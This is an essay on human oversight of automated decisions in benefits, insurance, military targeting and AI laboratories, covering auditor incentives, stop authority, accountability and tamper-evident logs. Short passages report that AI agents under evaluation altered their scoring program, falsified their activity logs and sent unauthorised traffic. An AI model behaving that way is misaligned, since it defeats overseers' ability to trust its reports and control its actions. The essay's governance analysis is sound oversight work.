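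In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealthcare because federal law overrides them, but he allowed two contract claims to continue, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. UnitedHealthcare's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make claim decisions. The court is therefore deciding whether people really made the decisions, which most human-oversight rules leave unclear. It isn't deciding whether each denial was medically wrong.

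In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over evidence that could help answer this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers the tool's development, the savings the company expected, its internal AI Review Board, and how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code or data, but the evidence on how it rewarded staff may be more useful, because a reviewer can have formal authority to overrule the software and still lose a bonus for doing so.

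The case is still far from a verdict. On 1 September 2026, the judge let UnitedHealth add a new defence and asked both sides to propose new deadlines (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). Under the timetable set in May, the case would have been ready for trial in December 2027, more than eight years after the company started using the tool. The number of patients affected is unknown, though UnitedHealth told the court that thousands of its current and former staff were involved in decisions to end coverage. No court has found that the company broke its promise or ordered it to change how it makes these decisions.

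### What the EU's AI Act leaves to the agency

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including software that public authorities use to grant, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. Four of its articles affect what a claimant could learn or challenge.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it | Which measures are proportionate, and how long a reviewer should spend on a case |
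| 26 | The agency must give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and tell those affected that it uses the system | How many reviewers to employ and how many cases each one gets |
| 27 | Before first use, public bodies and some companies must assess the risks to people's rights, and describe their plans for oversight and complaints | The agency writes its own assessment and sends the results to a regulator, but doesn't need approval |
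| 86 | On request, the agency must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | How much detail to give, and whether the decision was based on the system's output at all |

The woman in the disability case could use Article 86 to find out about the wages. But the article doesn't entitle her to a new decision, so she would still need to appeal under national law. An agency could also refuse to explain the system's role by arguing that its reviewer had decided on other grounds.

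The Act might not have covered Robodebt. Robodebt's averaging was simple arithmetic, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. The Act's entry on life and health insurance covers risk assessment and pricing but doesn't mention claims. A private insurer in Europe might therefore be able to use a tool like nH Predict without triggering these duties, unless it was acting for a public authority.

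Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The family of someone killed in a strike therefore can't use Article 86 to ask how targeting software contributed to it.

The high-risk duties for listed uses such as benefits were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them until 2 December 2027. It also moved the duties for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Agencies can use the extra time to train reviewers and test their systems, but people who lose benefits in the meantime can't rely on the postponed duties.

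### What US agencies have to offer

OMB memo M-25-21 on federal AI use goes further than the AI Act in calling for agencies to offer appeals. But agencies decide which systems are high-impact and when an appeal is appropriate. The memo doesn't separately require them to tell people that AI contributed to a decision. Someone who doesn't know that software was involved is unlikely to ask whether it matched the wrong person.

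An agency's chief AI officer can also waive the appeal requirement, for example if meeting it would increase risks overall. A waiver can't remove an appeal that a statute or the Constitution guarantees, so people who lose disability payments would keep their existing hearing rights. The memo's requirement matters more where people have no such rights, because a waiver could leave them with no appeal.

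Agencies' own reports may not show whether these appeals exist, as FedScoop found at the State Department. The Department of Health and Human Services labelled only two of its AI uses high-impact, so the memo required it to consider appeals for only those two.

CMS, which belongs to the same department, now runs its own AI-assisted review. Since January 2026, its WISeR pilot has used technology companies to review requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare in six states. CMS says licensed clinicians make every recommendation not to pay (Mondaq, *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, 2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, alleges that denial rates are inappropriately high. In March it sued CMS for failing to answer a request for records on the system's safeguards and performance. Without such records, outsiders can't tell whether clinicians check the software's recommendations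 before signing them.

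## Outside auditors and people with the power to stop

An auditor with access to CMS's records could find out how carefully its clinicians work. The public would learn this only if the auditor reported it honestly, which depends partly on who hires the auditor and who can dismiss them.

### Why auditors please their clients

Suppose a benefits agency pays a firm $30,000 a year to audit its closed cases. If the agency likes the first report, the firm can expect two more years of work. If the firm reports that reviewers approve files unread, it may lose $60,000 in future fees. A false report that all is well protects those fees and lets the firm avoid reworking any cases.

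The firm does risk a penalty, D, if someone catches it, which happens with probability q. Ignoring the trouble saved, lying pays whenever

q × D < $60,000

To deter the audit firm, the penalty has to exceed $6 million if the chance of detection is 1 per cent, but only $300,000 if it is 20 per cent. If someone other than the company being audited chooses the auditor each year, the audit firm has no future fees to protect, and the penalty only has to outweigh what it saves by skipping the work.

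Many auditors are too honest to make this calculation, but they can still favour a client without noticing. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed.

### Paying auditors for accuracy in Gujarat

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested whether different incentives make auditors more honest. They worked with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reports to the regulator.

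Under the rules, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper one at a textile plant would cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in the first group and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. They also arranged independent back-checks, in which staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced and repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically ten days after the original visit.

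In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

The standard deviation measures how widely readings usually vary. If an auditor reported 140, the back-check found 240 and the standard deviation was 100, Δ would be −1. The researchers averaged these scores separately for water and air, then averaged the two results. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

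Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, and 73 per cent of their readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit. Back-checks of the same group of plants found only 19 per cent of readings in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

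The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent, but 39 per cent of auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new ones. The improvement therefore didn't come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

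Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, mostly because their wastewater was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the heaviest penalties if auditors reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of cases below one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction is uncertain, because it falls by almost half if the highest 1 per cent of readings are capped.

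The experiment can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay helped, but it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the package cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, back-checkers began colluding with auditors.

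### When extra inspections achieve little

Inspecting the plants more often helped much less. In a parallel experiment reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Those plants complied only slightly more than others.

The researchers suspect that the extra inspectors went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to send inspectors, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations, the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

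A benefits agency would need both random and targeted checks. Suppose it stops 50,000 people's payments, and 1,000 of those decisions rest on a matching name alone. Of those 1,000, 30 per cent are wrong, compared with 1 per cent of the rest. An auditor with time for 100 cases would find about 30 errors by checking only name matches, but fewer than two in a random sample. Yet 490 of the 790 errors are in the other decisions, and a targeted search would miss them. A random sample also shows how common errors are overall, and the agency can't steer it away from embarrassing cases.

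### Checking judgements without a smokestack

Back-checkers in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again. A back-checker can verify some parts of an AI-assisted decision in much the same way, such as whether two dates of birth match, whether the reviewer opened the payroll record, and how old the newest image of a target was. For anything that takes judgement, such as whether a claimant is able to work, the back-checker has to decide the case again and may reasonably disagree with the auditor.

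The pattern of disagreement can still expose a biased auditor. Suppose back-checkers rework 40 cases and disagree with the auditor about ten. If they are equally strict, each disagreement is as likely to favour the agency as the claimant. The chance that the auditor sided with the agency in all ten would be

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

Such an auditor is almost certainly more lenient than the back-checkers, though this doesn't show who is right. The test also misses errors that both make, which could be common if they trained in the same office or use the same AI model.

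The bonus formula from Gujarat would also need to change. It averages positive and negative differences, so a reading that is too high can cancel out one that is too low. Applied to benefits decisions, it could give a perfect score to an auditor who approved one bad decision and criticised one good one.

Advanced AI models can also interfere with the evidence their auditors use. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. An auditor therefore needs logs from a separate system that the agents can't edit.

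Honest audits may also change less in an institution that, unlike Gujarat's dirtiest plants, has nothing to fear from a bad result.

### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

A regulator with too few experts may let a company do some of its own inspections. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises certain employees of aircraft manufacturers to check on its behalf that designs meet safety rules. These employees know the aircraft better than a visiting inspector would, and the FAA would need many more staff to replace them. But the manufacturer pays them and decides whether to promote them.

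Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a new flight-control function repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The House transportation committee's final report, published in September 2020, described how Boeing staff had planned in 2013 to present the function to outsiders as an addition to an existing one. Calling it new might have meant more certification work and pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

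The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey of the employees who did this work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent perceived undue pressure, and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

Delegation doesn't fully explain the crashes, because an FAA engineer who heard only about an addition to an old function might have missed the danger too. But the Boeing employee was in a weaker position than even the auditors under Gujarat's old rules, who could lose one client and still have others. OMB's in-house reviewers of high-impact AI have a similar weakness. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that NASA uses a separate team, with its own managers and budget, for software that could kill astronauts.

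### Who audits AI companies

New American audit arrangements mostly cover the companies that build the most advanced AI models, so they would do little for the woman whose benefits stopped because of someone else's wages.

Illinois is the furthest along in making audits compulsory. In July, its governor signed SB 315 (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*), which requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). When the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger (Fox 32 Chicago, *New Illinois laws in 2027*). The audits do not begin until 2028 (Tam, *United States*).

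SB 315 covers catastrophic risks, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*. It would presumably not cover software that wrongly stopped 50,000 people's benefits.

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. From 2029, anyone who audits the AI controls that state law requires must register with a state agency. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or have a financial interest that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. The rule presumably allows ordinary audit fees, since otherwise hardly anyone could sell an audit. A voluntary second tier gives some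 auditors a state credential.

An audit can also reduce a company's legal liability for harm caused by its AI, which gives companies a reason to buy audits and to look for auditors who will approve of them. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that moved some deadlines up by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing credentialed verifiers inside AI companies and creating a government-verified "kill switch".

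The White House accord of September 2026 calls for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia to use independent outside auditors and have a board committee oversee the reports. CBS News describes it as voluntary and non-binding, so a company could go back on its promise and drop its auditor without breaking the law.

In the same month, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. Anthropic cited bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues object that a bank supervisor doesn't depend on the bank for pay, follows known steps from a question to an order, and can freeze a product or block a dividend. They find none of this in Anthropic's plan. When they wrote in October, they knew of no laboratory that had said who outside the company could stop anything.

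The table compares these arrangements with the Gujarat experiment. Entries marked "presumably" are assumptions based on the usual practice, in which the audited party hires its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market that worked differently.

| Arrangement | Who selects the checker | Who pays | What the checker sees | Who can halt the activity | Status in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
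| Gujarat experiment | Researchers, at random | Central fund | Pollution at the plant | Regulator | Audits ran in 2009 and 2010 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Safety practices | No known power for the auditor | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| California registry | Presumably the client | Presumably the client | Controls required by state law | No known power for the auditor | Signed, with registration from 2029 or earlier |
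| White House accord | Presumably the company | Presumably the company | Presumably what the company agrees to show | The company | Voluntary pledge |
| Embedded evaluators | Presumably the laboratory | No independent funding in Anthropic's plan | What an employee can see | The laboratory | Announced in September |

Several bills in Congress would require independent audits or create ways to shut down dangerous systems, but Tam reports that none has become law.

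### The power to say no

An auditor can tell the benefits agency that its software mixes up people who share a name, but payments will keep stopping until someone with authority acts. Stop authority is the power of a named person to halt a decision or system without first getting others to agree. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord that stops the production line, and nobody may punish them for it.

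Rosenbacke and colleagues propose placing an independent supervisor with this power inside each AI laboratory. The supervisor could stop the laboratory from starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. All participating laboratories would contribute to a fund that pays the supervisor, much as the central fund paid auditors in Gujarat. The supervisor would not report to the chief executive, and would normally take a concern to a named senior manager, then to the board, then to an outside body, with a time limit at each step. An emergency stop would be short unless the outside body extended it, and the laboratory would have the right to a quick appeal.

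The power to stop would rest on a contract at first, because no law provides for it. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a laboratory could withdraw from the contract just when a stop would harm it most, so they expect lasting oversight to require legislation.

They also suggest four tests for any organisation that claims someone can stop its AI. The organisation must name the person who owns the decision, give the date the arrangement began, supply a number that someone else can measure, and show that someone has used the stop or tested it in front of an independent observer. If nobody has used or tested the stop, the organisation should say so.

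The benefits agency might pass all four tests with an answer like this invented one: Ana Silva, its head of appeals, has been able to suspend the matching software since 1 March. Reviewers challenged 60 recommendations last quarter, and 22 decisions changed. In June, Silva suspended the software for a day while outside auditors watched. An answer such as "trained staff oversee every decision" would fail all four tests.

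Rosenbacke and colleagues put more weight on the 22 changed decisions than on the number of stops, because frequent stops can mean either an alert supervisor or a badly run system. But an agency could raise the number of changed decisions by encouraging challenges to trivial ones. Three of the paper's four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review, so they have an interest in institutions adopting it.

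### A stop that nobody dares to use

Someone who halts a system causes an obvious delay and can rarely prove that halting it prevented harm. They may therefore never use their authority, and colleagues who expect them not to use it can ignore it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, which raised concerns about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of its powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. Using its strongest power earlier might not have helped, since it could have set off the same panic. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had cut off utilities at about one in ten plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had good reason to take its threats seriously.

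The power to stop a system is easier to use when the conditions for a stop are set in advance. The benefits agency could agree to suspend its software whenever an auditor finds more than two errors in a random sample of 100 cases. Silva then wouldn't have to persuade an annoyed minister each time. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, this rule would cause a needless stop about 8 per cent of the time. If the true rate were 5 per cent, it would fail to stop the software about 12 per cent of the time. A larger sample would reduce both risks but take more reviewer time. Officials could also manipulate the rule by changing what counts as an error, so someone outside the agency should define it.

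A needless stop does the most harm when a decision is urgent, as with first-time claims or strikes on mobile missile launchers. Suspending software that recommends stopping payments, or delaying a strike on a building, does much less harm.

The power to stop an AI system also helps only if someone understands the warning signs in time. OpenAI engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

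### Who can remove the inspector

The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department it investigates. The office can start an evaluation on its own initiative, as it did with the civilian-harm programme in 2024, but it can only recommend changes.

Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector’s Report* reports that the office finished that evaluation even though the inspector general was suddenly dismissed and a successor did not take over for nearly a year. The article, by a staff member of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict, also reports concerns about the office's political independence arising from the successor's actions and earlier ties to the Trump administration.

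President Trump had dismissed the inspector general, Robert Storch, in January 2025, along with more than a dozen counterparts at other agencies. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump did neither. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

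The office's report still criticised the department, so the dismissal didn't silence the office's staff. It may have made them more cautious about what to investigate next, but any evaluations they decided not to start would leave no public record.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose an outside body whose members would serve fixed three-year terms and could be removed only by a majority of the other members. The Pentagon's inspector general has no such protection. The president can dismiss the inspector general and also chooses the defense secretary.

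## Records, penalties and protection for people who object

A benefits reviewer who is tempted to approve a file unread faces much the same calculation as the audit firm tempted to file a false report. With a gain of G, a chance of detection q and a penalty D, skipping the check pays unless

q × D > G

If skipping a check is worth $100 in bonus and saved effort, and 2 per cent of skipped checks are detected, the penalty has to exceed $100/0.02, or $5,000, to deter it. An agency that can't fine anyone more than $1,000 would have to detect over 10 per cent of skipped checks.

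A penalty that deters a reviewer from skipping one check may not deter repeated skipping. Suppose each skipped check gains the reviewer $100 and has a 2 per cent chance of being detected, and the penalty is $5,100. If the reviewer skips 50 checks in a year, the chance that at least one is detected is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the agency imposes only one penalty for the whole year, the reviewer gains $5,000 and expects to lose about $3,200. Charging the penalty for each detected skip would fix this, but that isn't possible when the penalty is dismissal.

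Many reviewers would do the check even if there were no penalty for skipping it. Those who respond to threats probably care more about the chance of getting caught than about the size of the penalty. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (Nagin, 2013) reached that conclusion about crime. A large penalty with a 2 per cent chance of detection may therefore deter less than multiplying the two would suggest.

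### How institutions weaken the threat

To catch a skipped check, an auditor has to pick the case and then recognise what happened. If auditors sample 10 per cent of cases and recognise a fifth of the skipped checks in them, q is 2 per cent. If the agency then stops recording which documents its reviewers open, and auditors recognise only one in twenty, q falls to 0.5 per cent and the necessary penalty rises to $20,000. The written rule and penalty haven't changed, and the managers who decided what to log may have speed targets of their own.

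A fine on a public agency falls mostly on taxpayers, who also paid for the Robodebt settlement. If the agency covers the fine by leaving reviewers' posts empty, further mistakes become more likely. Partly for such reasons, Britain's data protection regulator has relied more on public reprimands than on fines for public bodies since 2022. In 2023 it halved a fine on the Ministry of Defence, to £350,000, for exposing the email addresses of Afghans seeking relocation to Britain. But reprimands give officials little reason to change if they can tolerate bad publicity.

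Penalising individuals avoids this problem, but the easiest person to penalise is the reviewer whose name is on the decision. If a manager assigns 100 cases to be checked in a day and each needs 20 minutes, the reviewer can't check them all, whatever the penalty. The reviewer can only refuse, resign or fake the checks, and the manager's target stays in place.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

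In the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off the emergency cooling pumps, and the press blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a crucial tank, and managers had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the backup driver might face charges. Federal investigators then reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and that Uber's system had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame because she had been looking away from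 the road, but she hadn't chosen to disable the automatic braking.

Elish writes about American perceptions of blame, not legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, which gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer. The accidents came to light slowly, and investigators had already traced the fault by the time most people heard about the accidents. Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly right after a highly publicised event, so the idea fits a mistaken strike better than benefits wrongly stopped over several months.

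Experiments support the idea that people shift blame towards the human. For *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues asked about 1,800 people to imagine a two-member team making harmful mistakes while processing bank loans. In one study, participants rated a worker's responsibility at 64 out of 100 when the teammate was an AI and 55 when it was another person. When they imagined being the worker, the ratings were 56 and 45. The effect appeared in all four studies, though the researchers didn't preregister them and nobody faced a real penalty. Real reviewers might also accept blame for a system they couldn't control.

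They may also lack the knowledge to prevent its mistakes. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulation assumes the responsible person can foresee and control the risks. With AI, the developer may know how a model tends to fail without knowing how an agency will use it, and the agency may not know the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, and give other companies a share of responsibility based on what they contributed, knew and could have prevented. The same test could divide responsibility within a benefits office, where the manager controls the caseload and the reviewer controls only how to spend the time available.

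British financial regulation already works a little like this. Banks must name the senior managers responsible for particular areas, and regulators can fine those who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches. In 2018, TSB's move to a new computer system locked many customers out of their accounts. A regulator later fined the bank's former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure that TSB properly managed the project's supplier. A benefits agency could similarly name the official who sets its daily caseload.

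### Does having to explain a decision make people check it?

If it does, an institution could rely less on penalties. The errors it would need to prevent can be common. Skitka's *Automation* reports an experiment in which 80 students performed simulated flight tasks, some with the help of an automated monitor. The monitor failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had it missed an average of 2.4 of those six, while students without it missed 0.2. The monitor also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.9 of them despite contradictory readings from gauges they knew to be accurate. Even so, students with the monitor did slightly better across all 100 events.

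Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then used a similar simulation to test whether accountability reduces automation bias. Participants who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of it. The result is encouraging, but a short laboratory session can't show whether the effect would last for years in an office with a quota.

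Other results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat. They made more errors when their automated aid was right 60 per cent of the time than when it was right 80 per cent, but accountability eliminated the difference. However, *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found no significant effect from imposing accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

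Telling people that they are responsible for a decision seems to be a weak way to get them to check an AI system's advice. In *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), participants chose job applicants with help from an AI dashboard. Reminding them that the decision was their responsibility did not make them check more, but warning them that the system could make errors did. A signature box that reads "I take responsibility for this decision" may therefore prompt less checking than a list of the software's recent mistakes.

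Paying reviewers for accuracy isn't a reliable solution either. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to review AI suggestions while extracting emissions data from company reports, and a bonus for good performance had no consistent effect. Requiring people to correct the errors they flagged made them accept more wrong suggestions, presumably because accepting was less work. A benefits agency that wants written reasons should therefore require them for accepting a recommendation as well as for rejecting it.

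Who is asking may partly explain these differences. In a review of the research, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder. Accountability works best when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to someone who is well informed, cares about accuracy and has not revealed an opinion. People who learn about the accountability only after deciding tend to defend what they did, and people who already know what the listener wants tend to agree with it. The second problem applies to a reviewer who reports to a manager with a backlog, because the reviewer knows the manager wants cases cleared quickly.

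Lerner and Tetlock also favoured asking people how they reached a decision over judging them by the result. In three later experiments, de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga (*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, 2011) found that accountability for process improved judgement in simple tasks but not in more complex ones. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, 2014) add that laboratory participants usually didn't know which procedure their evaluators preferred, so they had to think of one they could defend. In a real office, staff know which procedure they are expected to follow and can follow it without thinking.

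In a longer experiment, reported in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different forms of accountability for ten months. The forecasters predicted political events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Those held accountable for accuracy forecast better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those held accountable for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others.

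Forecasters can be judged by results because they eventually learn, for example, whether North Korea tested a missile. A benefits agency could judge its reviewers this way only if someone independent reworked a sample of their cases. That would suit judgements about a person's ability to work, but asking reviewers about their procedure may be enough when the task is to compare two dates of birth.

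### What a usable record contains

Anyone judging either the procedure or the result needs a record of the decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording five stages, which might look like this for the woman who shares a name with someone else.

| Stage | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Software version 3.2 matched the names. The payroll record showed a different date of birth, but the reviewer did not open it. |
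| Challenge | A colleague had warned that batch lists hid dates of birth. The head of operations overrode the warning and gave no reason. |
| Decision | The named reviewer approved the stop at 4.50 p.m., as the 97th of 100 cases that day. |
| Chance to reverse it | The agency could cancel the stop until the end of the month. |
| What happened next | She appealed, and the agency restored her payments nine weeks later. |

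Rosenbacke and colleagues don't ask for a record of the reviewer's caseload, but without it an auditor would see only a careless reviewer. Their proposal covers earlier decisions that make a later one almost inevitable, so an agency should also record who chose the matching rule. An independent supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Secrecy could justify withholding a record's contents but not hiding that it exists, which would matter a great deal for military targeting.

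The agency could still change the entry after the woman complains. A tamper-evident log makes this detectable by using a hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of text. Changing even one character produces a completely different fingerprint. Each entry in the log also includes the fingerprint of the entry before it:

fingerprint of entry n = H(entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

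In a hash-chained log, each entry stores a fingerprint of the entry before it. Suppose an official edits entry 500 to claim that the reviewer opened the payroll record. The fingerprint of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. The official could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide the edit, but an outside auditor who had kept a copy of the latest fingerprint from the day before the edit could still detect it. An agency that holds the only copy of its log can rewrite the whole chain undetected.

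Fingerprints also cannot reveal an entry that was never made, so the payment system would have to refuse any stop order without a matching entry in the log.

### Requiring evidence from separate sources

*Governing Actions, Not Agents*, a proposal from June 2026, would go further and require facts to be independently confirmed before an AI agent can act. The agent first submits the action it proposes, and a central system gives that request a unique number. The agent then asks separate sources to confirm one fact each. Each source includes the request number and an expiry time in its answer, and signs it with a key that only that source holds. The central system refuses the action unless every required answer is present, valid, unexpired and consistent with a fixed rule.

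In one of the proposal's examples, an AI agent would need confirmation of the patient's record, the doctor's licence and the drug's safety with the patient's other medicines before prescribing a controlled drug. A benefits agency could require the claimant's date of birth, signed by the payroll company, and a signed confirmation that the claimant had received notice. The reviewer couldn't invent this evidence or reuse evidence from another case.

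The proposal comes with working software but has not been tried in a real institution. It also acknowledges that a signature shows who confirmed a fact, not whether the fact is true. Before the strike in Minab, the office that ran the targeting database could have truthfully signed that the site was listed as a Guard facility. To check that listing, the rule would have had to require a recent image and someone competent to interpret it. Each confirmation also takes time, so an institution that wants speed can shorten the list of required facts or decide that an action isn't risky enough to need them.

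A log can show that a payroll record was open on the reviewer's screen for four minutes, but not whether the reviewer thought about the case. If managers require four minutes, reviewers will learn to leave the file open for that long. Correct decisions don't prove that the reviewer thought about the case either, because if 2 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, someone who approves everything unread will be right 98 per cent of the time.

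### People who report or refuse

Colleagues often know things that the log doesn't record. A reviewer may know that the whole office approves files unread, and an analyst may know that a commander always dismisses alerts about old images. How well the law protects them if they object depends on where they work.

| Worker | Main protection | Important gap |
|---|---|---|
| US federal benefits reviewer | The law bars retaliation for reporting lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or serious danger, or for refusing an order that would break a law or rule | An unreasonable quota may break no rule |
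| Safety staff at a leading AI developer in California | Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected reports of catastrophic dangers and of breaches of the act | It covers only employees who work on such risks, and not smaller harms |
| Worker in the EU | The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act | The directive leaves out classified information, and the Act's main high-risk duties don't apply yet |
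| US intelligence analyst | The law protects reports to supervisors, inspectors general and Congress's intelligence committees, including from loss of a security clearance | Analysts generally can't take a retaliation case to court |
| Member of the US armed forces | The law protects reports to inspectors general, Congress and the chain of command | Courts-martial presume that orders are lawful, so anyone who refuses one takes a serious risk |

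The analyst's position is especially weak. Revealing classified information to a journalist can be a crime, so an analyst who objects depends for protection on officials such as inspectors general, whom the president can dismiss. Refusing to work on a target is also risky, because relying on an old image is careless but not necessarily illegal.

Employers can also discourage reports through contracts. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped this practice after Vox reported it. Some AI workers criticise their employers openly and stay in their jobs. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and has said the company doesn't yet have a plan for making superintelligent AI safe.

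Retaliation seems to be common elsewhere. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears US federal employees' appeals, surveyed them in 2010. About a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report of wrongdoing said they had experienced reprisals or threats. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that 82 per cent of named employees who exposed large corporate frauds said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Both results rely on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and the corporate frauds were unusually serious.

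According to a 2018 report in The Daily Beast, six intelligence agencies had upheld only one of 190 complaints of retaliation. Perhaps most of the complaints were weak, but investigators who work for the accused agency may also have been reluctant to uphold them.

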